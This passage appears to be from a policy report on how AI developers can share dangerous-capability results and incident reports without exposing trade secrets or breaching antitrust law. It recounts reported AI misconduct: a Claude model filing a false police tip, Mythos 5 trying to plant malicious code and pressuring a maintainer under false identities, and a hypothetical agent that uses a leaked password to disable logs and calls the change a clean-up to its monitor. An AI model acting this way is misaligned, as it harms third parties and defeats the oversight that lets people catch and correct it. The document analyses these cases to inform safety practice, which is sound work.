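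### Subtracting the public baseline

Developers can use these documents to check what a private exchange would add to public information. They can list every fact in the message they want to send, cross out those the recipient could already obtain just as cheaply and in the same detail, and examine only what is left. This is usually information that competitors would otherwise get later, in less detail or not at all, such as results for unreleased models and accounts of methods that failed. No court has adopted this method as a legal test, but it closely follows the Commission's reasoning.

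Suppose a developer finishes testing a new model six weeks before it plans to publish the system card and put the model on sale. The model scored 71% on a published test of practical virology, up from the 58% listed in its predecessor's system card. The developer's safety team drafts a message to its competitors containing the following facts.

| Fact in the message | Already public? | What a competitor could learn | What to do |
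|---|---|---|---|
| The test and how to score it | Yes | Nothing new | Share |
| The old model scored 58% | Yes | Nothing new | Share |
| The new model scored 71% | Not for six weeks | How much the next product has improved | Leave out the score and say that current methods can produce models with this ability |
| Final testing ended last week | No | That a launch is probably near | Leave out |
| Most of the gain came on questions about growing viruses | Perhaps never | Where safeguards need strengthening, but little about the market | Share |
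| Two ways of drawing out the model's full ability failed | Perhaps never | Which experiments it can skip | Share only if others need it to repeat the test properly |

The score matters commercially because competitors could act on it during those six weeks. One might bring forward its own release or press large customers to sign annual contracts before they see the new model. Another that had planned to cut prices in response to a much stronger model might drop the plan on learning that the improvement is modest. Once the system card is out, the score no longer gives any competitor advance notice.

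Without the score, competitors can still run this test on their own models and focus on questions about growing viruses. They may guess that the sender has a new model, but they probably assume every leading developer is training one.

A developer also has to consider what competitors could work out by combining the facts left after redaction with public ones. For example, if the safety team deletes the new model's score of 71% but writes that it gained 13 points over the previous model, any competitor can add 13 to the previous model's published score of 58%.

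After a model launches, the safety information that companies still withhold is mostly detail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers at AI companies study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how they train and monitor their models. These documents are rarely detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argues that companies need enough detail to reproduce one another's safety measures and test whether they work. Those details are less likely than an early score to reveal a coming product, but they may be valuable trade secrets.

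### How much safety value lies in the unpublished part?

METR has compared Anthropic's public risk report with fuller versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment on the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

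Another developer that relied on the public report might copy Anthropic's monitoring and overestimate the protection it gives. The withheld examples of failed monitoring would correct that mistake and need not reveal a price, a customer or a launch date, though they might help someone evade the monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

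Some evidence has both safety value and commercial value. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

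METR then examined the speed-up itself, with access to scores of unreleased models and internal training data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of this material because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

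Even so, competitors can learn a good deal from the published part. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to Brinsa, METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. A competitor can use these findings to estimate how good Anthropic's next models will be, and antitrust authorities worry about that kind of prediction. The redactions seem instead to protect how Anthropic achieved the speed-up. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the company's head of UK and Ireland calls the missing material "highly commercially sensitive" (White, 2026). The phrase is therefore closer in meaning to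 "trade secret" than to the Commission's term.

### Would publishing everything solve the problem?

If developers published all their safety evidence, they would have little left to exchange privately. Cotra favours publishing as much as possible, partly because private exchanges of detailed information between competitors are legally and socially difficult. People have tried to arrange such exchanges and found it very hard. Unlike even a lawful private exchange, publication also lets outside scientists check the evidence, and they have less to gain from rapid development than company employees do.

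But some findings, such as working jailbreaks, are too dangerous to publish, and developers would still have to share them privately. Instructions for disabling a monitor are also too dangerous, because a future model might learn from them how to evade it. Cotra does not expect complete openness either, since investigators have limited time and companies will redact intellectual property. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

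Publishing information can also create antitrust problems. The European Commission warns that firms may use public announcements to signal their intentions to competitors, especially when an announcement concerns future conduct and does not commit the firm to its customers. The Commission would be suspicious, for example, if a few firms in a market that is hard to enter kept publishing their research costs or the cost of adapting to environmental rules without apparent benefit to consumers. Regularly publishing the cost of AI safeguards could raise similar suspicions. The Commission also advises firms against announcing plans that depend on what competitors do. A developer could safely publish its test results, but not announce that it would delay its next model as long as two named competitors delayed theirs.

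American law also restricts some public statements. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had explained on a call with stock analysts how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The agency treated this as an invitation to collude, although anyone could listen to the call. Making a statement in a blog post instead of a private meeting therefore does not by itself remove the legal risk for developers.

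An outside evaluator can sometimes publish the useful part of a company's non-public information without passing the rest to competitors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for an assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR published one report that all four companies could read, and except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. This approach worked much less well in the later study of Anthropic's research, because the informative evidence was also what the company most wanted to keep from competitors.

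The British committee has proposed another way to deal with that evidence. In a reply to Anthropic on 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair accepts that there is a case for not publishing the evidence but asks for a confidential copy of the unredacted report by 11 December. A parliamentary committee does not compete with Anthropic, so giving it the report would not be an exchange between competitors. The committee could then judge the risk, but other developers would still not receive any warning they need from the redacted pages.

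## What do dangerous-capability results tell a rival?

Testers design a dangerous-capability evaluation by choosing a threat, such as a break-in at a power company's network, and writing tasks that represent steps in carrying it out. In a cyberattack test, the model might have to use a hidden flaw in a program to take control of it. In a biology test, it might have to explain from laboratory notes why a procedure failed. The testers usually switch off some safeguards first, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They then grade the results and compare the score with a threshold, which may reflect how well human experts do on the same tasks.

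A model's score on a dangerous-capability test depends heavily on how the testers draw out its ability. A model that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. Better tools, more time to reason and extra training can also raise the score. A useful record of the test therefore includes these methods as well as the tasks, the score, the date and the exact version of the model, which may be a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). The record may also include what the test cost.

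Competitors can learn something about the business from most of these items. A checkpoint's name and date show that a new model exists and roughly how far its training has come. Costs can be just as revealing, and nobody needs them to judge whether the model can break into a network. If a developer spent $4,000 on 200 tasks, and the log records two million tokens (word fragments) per task, running the model costs $10 per million tokens. Once the model is on sale, a competitor can compare that figure with the list price and estimate the profit margin.

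### Reading a capability trajectory

One score shows how capable a model was when it was tested, but a competitor with several scores can estimate how fast a developer's models are improving and how capable the next one is likely to be. The competitor first checks that the tests used the same tasks and similar methods, since a switch from one attempt per task to five could look like progress. It then calculates the rate of improvement and extends it to the next model's likely release date, which it may be able to narrow down from information about training compute.

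For example, a developer might share that its checkpoints scored 20% on a cyberattack test in January, 35% in March and 50% in May. At that rate, the score would reach 80% in September. A competitor that plans to launch its own security product that month can compare 80% with the score it expects from its own model. If it expects 60%, it might launch in July instead. If it expects 90%, it can worry less about losing customers and keep its price high.

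The forecast is rough. The same line would reach 110% the following January, which is impossible. A more realistic method assumes that the model's ability rises steadily while its score follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. This curve also gives about 80% in September, but only 94% in January. Errors in the original scores matter more. If each score could be wrong by five points, the true scores for January and May might be 25% and 45%, or 15% and 55%. The straight-line forecast for September then ranges from 65% to 95%.

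### How well do a few scores predict others?

A competitor does not always need results from the test it cares about. Models that do well on one difficult test tend to do well on others, and the research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index built from mathematics tests. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

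σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose two questions have *a* = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. A model of ability 1 should answer the easier one correctly 73% of the time and the harder one 27% of the time. If its ability rises to 2, the figures become 88% and 50%. A competitor that knows the questions' difficulties can therefore estimate the model's ability from its results on one set and use that estimate to predict its likely results on another.

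The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests. It adds that Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them private, so its scores can't be compared directly with public ones. A competitor that saw only one internal score would struggle to interpret it. But if it also saw the internal scores of a few released models, it could use those models' public scores to convert the score approximately to the public scale.

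These predictions assume that one general ability lies behind all the tests, which is only partly true. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It had not sped up on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Progress in practical biology may differ, so a competitor would be unwise to predict a virology score from coding results alone.

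### How steadily do capability scores rise?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists dated index scores for released models. Readers can use them to check how well a competitor that knew the release date could have predicted a model's score in 2025 by drawing a straight line through two of the developer's earlier scores. The comparison below skips some models released in between, such as o3-pro and GPT-5.1.

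| Two earlier scores | Next model | Straight-line forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, 142.28 (December 2024); o3, 146.76 (April 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 151.0 | 150.00 |
| OpenAI o3, 146.76 (April 2025); GPT-5, 150.00 (August 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.6 | 152.03 |
| Claude Opus 4, 143.06 (May 2025); Opus 4.1, 143.84 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 145.0 | 149.93 |

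The forecast for GPT-5 is off by one point. The forecast for GPT-5.2 is off by 1.6 points, which is hardly better than assuming no improvement. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 is almost five points too low. That is roughly half a year of progress at OpenAI's pace, since its best score rose by about ten points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2. But a line through the scores of Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which Anthropic released in September 2025, and which scored 146.42) would have missed Opus 4.5 by less than a point. Two scores can therefore give a good forecast or a very poor one, depending on which two the competitor has, and the competitor cannot tell in advance which forecast to trust.

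Scores from unreleased models are most valuable when the trend changes. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Competitors that relied on the older trend would have kept underestimating new models until enough had come out to show the change. Anyone who could see scores from unreleased models would have noticed the change earlier.

In an October 2026 study, METR's estimate of Anthropic's growth on the index was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to an educational page by Globaia. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put growth at 1.9 times its previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make more than 11 months' worth of the old progress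 in six months, so a competitor that planned for only six months' worth would badly underestimate it.

But METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on the study, interviewed employees and saw a lot of internal data, and they could not determine the rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. A competitor with three leaked scores would know much less, but that might be enough if it only wants to find out whether its rival's next model will probably beat its own.

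### Which dangerous abilities do customers pay for?

A rival can learn more about a future product from a dangerous-capability score when customers want the same ability that worries safety teams. In computer security, what customers want and what worries safety teams overlap almost completely. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal exploit them or help the software's owner repair them, and the owner may pay well for that help. A cyberattack score is therefore close to a measure of how well the model would perform as a security product.

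In biology, only some dangerous capabilities have much commercial value. Pharmaceutical companies want a model that can explain why a cell culture died, and someone trying to grow a virus might want one too. Far fewer customers need advice on making a virus spread more easily. Developers could reveal less commercial information in a warning by testing steps that only an attacker would take, but a competitor can still treat the results as evidence of the model's general ability.

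Of the abilities that safety teams test, autonomous work is the closest to what most business customers buy. Safety teams worry about models that can act for a long time without supervision, and employers want to delegate long tasks. METR measures this ability as a time horizon, based on how long a task would take a person. Globaia reports that the horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. AI developers also use this ability themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

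Some evidence suggests that capability scores matter less to competition than they once did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that companies increasingly compete on cost, reliability and practical usefulness. If all the leading models can do a job, a customer may choose the cheapest. But a small lead can still be worth a lot, because the market is growing fast and many customers have yet to choose a supplier. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025.

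### What can a competitor still infer after redaction?

In the cyberattack example, the developer could first remove the dates. The competitor would know that the scores had risen from 20% to 35% to 50%, but not whether this took four months or two years. This works only if the developer sends all three results together. If it sends each one as soon as its test ends, the competitor can work out the timing from the dates of the messages.

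Without the checkpoint names, a competitor cannot tell whether the three scores come from one model at different stages of training or from a small, a medium and a large model that the developer trained at the same time. In the second case, the scores don't show how fast the developer's models are improving. The competitor also cannot tell whether the model that scored 50% is nearly finished or has months of training ahead.

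Finally, the developer can replace the scores with a statement that current methods can produce a model that completes some realistic attacks without help. The competitor can still infer that somebody had such a model by the date of the message. If it knows the sender, it also knows the minimum that developer can do, and the choice of test may show which kinds of attack the model is good at. The competitor cannot calculate a rate of improvement from a single notice or predict September's score with any confidence.

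Always sending such notices would weaken this protection. If every developer promised to warn the others within a week of crossing a threshold, the others would know from a developer's silence that it had not crossed it. A neutral body could hide more by collecting the notices and passing them on at irregular intervals without the senders' names. The delay would also give competitors less time to prepare.

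### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can avoid sharing results from unreleased models by testing each other's public ones. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and July 2025. OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The companies examined what the models tended to do in difficult situations and did not try to measure the most harm they could cause.

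OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, testers tried to trick each model into revealing a password in its hidden instructions, and both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made more things up. In tests for scheming, such as deceiving people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall.

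Anthropic found no extreme misbehaviour in any of the models it tested. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with harmful requests more than comparable Claude models did. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that those three models gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

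Small differences between the companies' scores do not mean much. OpenAI's human testers found some of the attacks by working with particular models, and the company then tried the same prompts on the others, which might have had different weaknesses. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for errors by its automatic grader. A competitor that receives only a score cannot spot such errors.

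The exercise revealed little about future products because anyone could already buy access to the models, although ordinary customers could not have relaxed the safeguards. When the companies published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which was not part of the exchange. Some findings did matter commercially, since a model that refuses 70% of difficult questions will frustrate customers. If OpenAI had learned that about an unreleased Claude model, its sales staff could have used the finding.

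The companies that ran these tests also did not entirely trust each other. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in August because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly breached its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. An engineer can use the same access to test a model's safety or to study its programming skill.

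### Would testing unreleased models be riskier?

Restricting the tests to released models means that customers are already using a model by the time a competitor finds its faults. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted this limit because they feared regulators' attention. Felstead notes in the longer 2025 paper that a competitor with access to non-public models might infer market-sensitive information from them.

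A tester from a rival developer could learn competitively sensitive information without asking any improper questions. The speed of the model's answers is a clue to its size and running costs. Its knowledge of recent events shows roughly when its training data end. A few ordinary programming tasks would show whether it is better than the tester's own next product, and the tester may need to set such tasks anyway to check whether the model writes secure code.

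Felstead nevertheless thinks that testing each other's models is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and would probably survive the rule of reason. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a new testing agreement.

To test an unreleased model without access to it, a tester can send the test to the developer, who runs it and reports only whether the model passed. The tester has to trust the developer to run the test properly and not to train future models on the questions. An outside evaluator could solve both problems, but the companies would still have to agree on what it may say. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over evaluators' publications because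 they worry about trade secrets.

### Comparing forms of disclosure

| Form | What another safety team can do with it | What a competitor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed or not | Start testing for the ability and review its safeguards | A minimum level of ability; repeated notices also show when it changed |
| Score band | Judge how urgent the problem is | A rough comparison with its own model |
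| Full score | Check whether a repeated test gives a similar result | A precise point on the capability trajectory |
| Transcripts | See how the model succeeded and whether the grader made mistakes | The model's tools, style and methods, and sometimes version names |
| Model access | Try new tests and find failures its owner missed | Most of what customers would learn after the launch |

Risk generally increases from the top of the table to the bottom, but how often a developer reports can change the order. One exact score for a model that has been on sale for months is harmless, but monthly score bands for models in development may not be. In the cyberattack example, the developer might report bands of 0–24%, 25–49% and 50–74% in January, March and May. Any straight line that fits these bands reaches at least 76% in September, so they give a rival nearly the same forecast as the exact scores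 would.

Even a threshold notice, which looks safest, carries a legal risk that depends on what the recipients have promised to do. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer tells the others when its model fails a dangerous-capability test, and all of them then pause work on similar models. If they have agreed to pause, a bare notice of failure leads several competitors to limit their output at once, and a court might condemn the arrangement under the per se rule. The same notice carries much less risk if each recipient decides for itself how to respond.

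### Are coarse results useless for safety?

Safety researchers have good reason to dislike thresholds and bands, which can hide how close a result is to the limit. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Likewise, reporting only that the company's early warning threshold was "not crossed" would have hidden that the result was close and that METR thought a crossing plausible.

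Coarse results are also hard to check. METR explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its later study could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers who see only the conclusion cannot tell whether they would have reached it themselves. In Anthropic's letter to a British parliamentary committee, White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and calls this a trade-off.

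Even so, the conclusion was enough to get people's attention. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding on the day METR published it, and the committee wrote to Anthropic about three weeks later. A conclusion can also alert other developers, who, unlike the public, can run the test on their own models. For that they need to know which ability to look for, which tasks to use and how to draw the ability out. The sender's score does not show whether their own model is dangerous.

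Recipients need some way to check that they are running the test properly, and a released model can provide it without anyone having to disclose a score for a future product. Suppose the sender reports that its method gets a score of 42% from a model that anyone can buy. If a recipient gets only 25% from the same model, it knows that its method is missing something and can correct the problem before testing its unreleased models.

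This solution fails when the dangerous ability is entirely new. Every released model might score close to zero, and a recipient could not tell whether the test was bad or the models were harmless. The sender could provide a few edited transcripts that show the method working. It could also ask a government tester, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to run the test on the unreleased model. The institute could then confirm to other developers that the method works, without telling them the score.

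## What does an incident report reveal besides the incident?

An incident report describes what a model did, or what somebody did with it, while a dangerous-capability test shows what a model could do. Engineers write incident reports to explain a failure, so they tend to include anything that might be relevant, such as the product, how many people used it, the customer and how long the company took to notice the failure.

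### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often call "incident reporting". Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary and aims to prevent future harm. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and repairing the damage, done mainly by the affected company's own staff.

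Suppose an AI agent uses a flaw in a popular software tool to reach systems it shouldn't have access to. Disconnecting the agent is response, notifying a state agency is reporting, and telling other developers to check the tool is sharing. Sharing routinely gives competitors information. Response can too if the flaw affects several companies, because their engineers may talk directly and hurriedly, before a lawyer can review the messages.

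The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that authorities will get unreliable reports if their deadlines assume a company has already found the root cause.

### What must developers report to the authorities?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute covers four kinds of event:

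- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

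The report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. The office may pass them to other parts of government but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it will publish an annual summary without company names.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Reports under the Code should cover the model involved, the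 chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. The Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

A European report can therefore contain much of what a competitor would want to know, whereas a Californian one does not have to name the model. Neither report goes to competitors, which protects the company's commercial information but means other developers get no warning unless the authority or the company tells them separately.

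### Which parts of a report do other developers need?

| Field | What other safety teams need | What a competitor could learn about the business |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The kind of conduct and the conditions that allowed it | What a new product is for, if the report describes the task in detail |
| Model and version | Usually only the type of model | That a new version exists and how far along it is |
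| Whether it is released | Whether the usual safeguards were on | An unannounced product |
| Product and customer affected | Nothing, unless they share a customer or supplier | Who buys the product, and who may now want to switch |
| Number of users | A rough idea of the scale | Sales and growth |
| Detection method and delay | How to find similar cases and how far back to look | Weaknesses in the company's monitoring |
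| Root cause | What to check in their own systems | Training and testing methods |
| Fix | What works | Safeguard design, cost and effect on speed |
| Date of the fix | Nothing, unless they rely on the same software | When a delayed product can go ahead, and how long customers remain exposed |

Two figures in an incident report can together reveal a third that the report leaves out. If a report says that a fault affected 12,000 people, or 0.4% of those who used a coding assistant that day, a competitor can divide 12,000 by 0.4% and learn that the assistant has three million daily users. Either figure alone would show roughly how serious the fault was.

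The name of a supplier can matter more to safety than the name of a customer. One outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, built all four of the security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. Any other developer that used this partner had reason to check its own tests. Anthropic could have asked the partner to warn its other clients, which would have protected them without telling competitors who works with whom.

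One of the four incidents involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic described as roughly as capable as Mythos 5. A competitor that heard this privately would have learned that Anthropic had a second model at that level. The comparison also had some safety value, because it suggests that a difference in ability probably does not explain why the research model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real, while Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that its target was real. But when Anthropic replayed the situation, the research model usually continued, so the one time it stopped is weak evidence of better conduct.

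The root cause is useful to other developers, but a company may get it wrong at first. In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe it was attacking a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had acted recklessly. A developer that relied on the first account would have checked its network settings, while the second account gave it reason to test its models as well.

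Several fields in an incident report would help a competitor's sales staff more than its pricing department. A salesperson who knows that another company took ten weeks to notice a fault can mention it to a bank's security team. This raises little concern under antitrust law, since pointing out a competitor's faults to win customers is a form of competition. A greater danger is that developers might agree never to mention incidents to customers, which would restrict competition over safety.

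The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows recipients to use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations and safeguards. This also bars them from using incident details in sales pitches. The restriction covers only what members learn through the agreement, so it should be easier to defend than a general promise of silence.

### Anthropic's October report

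Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies and notified each agency.

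In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police form. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

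Other developers can act on that explanation without knowing anything about Anthropic's business. If they test web agents with similar instructions, they can look for the same gap. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. That delay shows other developers how far back they should search their logs. A private warning could have given the delay as "more than two months" and been just as helpful.

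Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Leaving out a name works only if the affected organisation also stays silent. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) named the police department the day after Anthropic's report and quoted the department's statement that officers had known nothing until Anthropic told them that week.

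A private version could have added some of the missing detail. Other developers would want to know what type of software flaw it was and why monitoring failed to stop the model, but the name of the affected organisation would not help them. They would also want to know how often each kind of conduct occurred and whether newer models did it less. That comparison would be commercially sensitive if it included an unreleased model. The exercise with random web pages might interest a competitor as a way of producing tests, which would make it a possible trade secret, but it would not reveal Anthropic's prices or launch plans.

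The fix could have revealed more. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. A competitor that learned this early might have guessed that work on web agents would slow down. It might also have drawn wider conclusions from OpenAI's training pause in September.

### The July incident at Britain's AI Security Institute

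The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a failure in AISI's own testing. Between 25 and 28 July, models being tested for cyberattack skills took harmful action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm.

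AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none. OpenAI's sales staff might use this comparison with customers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so customers would not use the models in this form. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. A private report that gave the counts without these conditions would be more useful for sales than for safety work.

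Other developers also need two figures from the detection field: the time from the first harmful action to its discovery, and the time from discovery to containment. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the conduct had begun up to three days earlier. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the tests as they ran.

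AISI could freely publish the incident's causes and its fixes because it has no customers to lose. It is restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring, and checking that models can solve its tasks in the intended way. A commercial developer could share the same three measures without revealing anything about its market plans.

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation at the same time as Anthropic's. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often argued on poor grounds that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies'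 models, so competitors could not dismiss the incident as Anthropic's problem.

AISI could privately give each developer the detailed results for its own models. A private version of Anthropic's report might instead have shown how its next models behaved in the same test. Anthropic published such a comparison for an earlier incident. In a simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had sent competitors those figures before releasing the newer models, they would have learned that it could soon offer customers a safer product.

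### Near misses

A report on a near miss can show both what failed and what worked, because something stopped the harm. Near misses are also likely to be more common than serious incidents, which gives developers more cases to learn from. Felstead says developers should exchange information about incidents, including near misses, so that one company does not repeat another's mistakes.

Reporting laws capture few near misses, since most of their categories require actual harm. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary sharing better suited to these events, because authorities that demanded a report on every anomaly might overlook the serious ones. But near misses often involve models that a company is still testing or using only internally, so no customer notices and the company has no need to explain itself in public.

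Companies that mention near misses may say very little about them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, states that pre-release models had exploited errors in the setup of their test environments without compromising any outside system. Another developer can learn from this that such errors occur, but not which ones to look for.

A good description of a single near miss would teach other developers more than a count of near misses, and it would reveal less about the company. Counts would not help much because a company that reports 40 may simply monitor its models better than one that reports four. Monthly counts, like counts of blocked requests, could also reveal how heavily a company's models are used.

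### A near-miss report in full and trimmed

Suppose a developer's safety team writes this report for its own managers:

> On 3 March, an agent running checkpoint 14 of Heron 2, the company's next coding model, was speeding up payment software for a pilot with Eastfield Bank. After 19 hours, it found a password that an engineer had left in a test file. It used the password to prepare a change that would have switched off activity logs on 2,400 servers, because logging slowed the software down. An engineer noticed the change in a routine review and rejected it. The automated monitor had approved it after reading the agent's explanation, in which the agent described the change as a clean-up. A search of the 31,000 tasks that Heron 2 agents had run since 1 February found two similar attempts. Heron 1 had made none in comparable work. The monitor now examines an agent's actions before its explanation,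 which adds 6% to the cost of each task. All servers will have the new monitor by 20 March, before the bank's staff get access in April.

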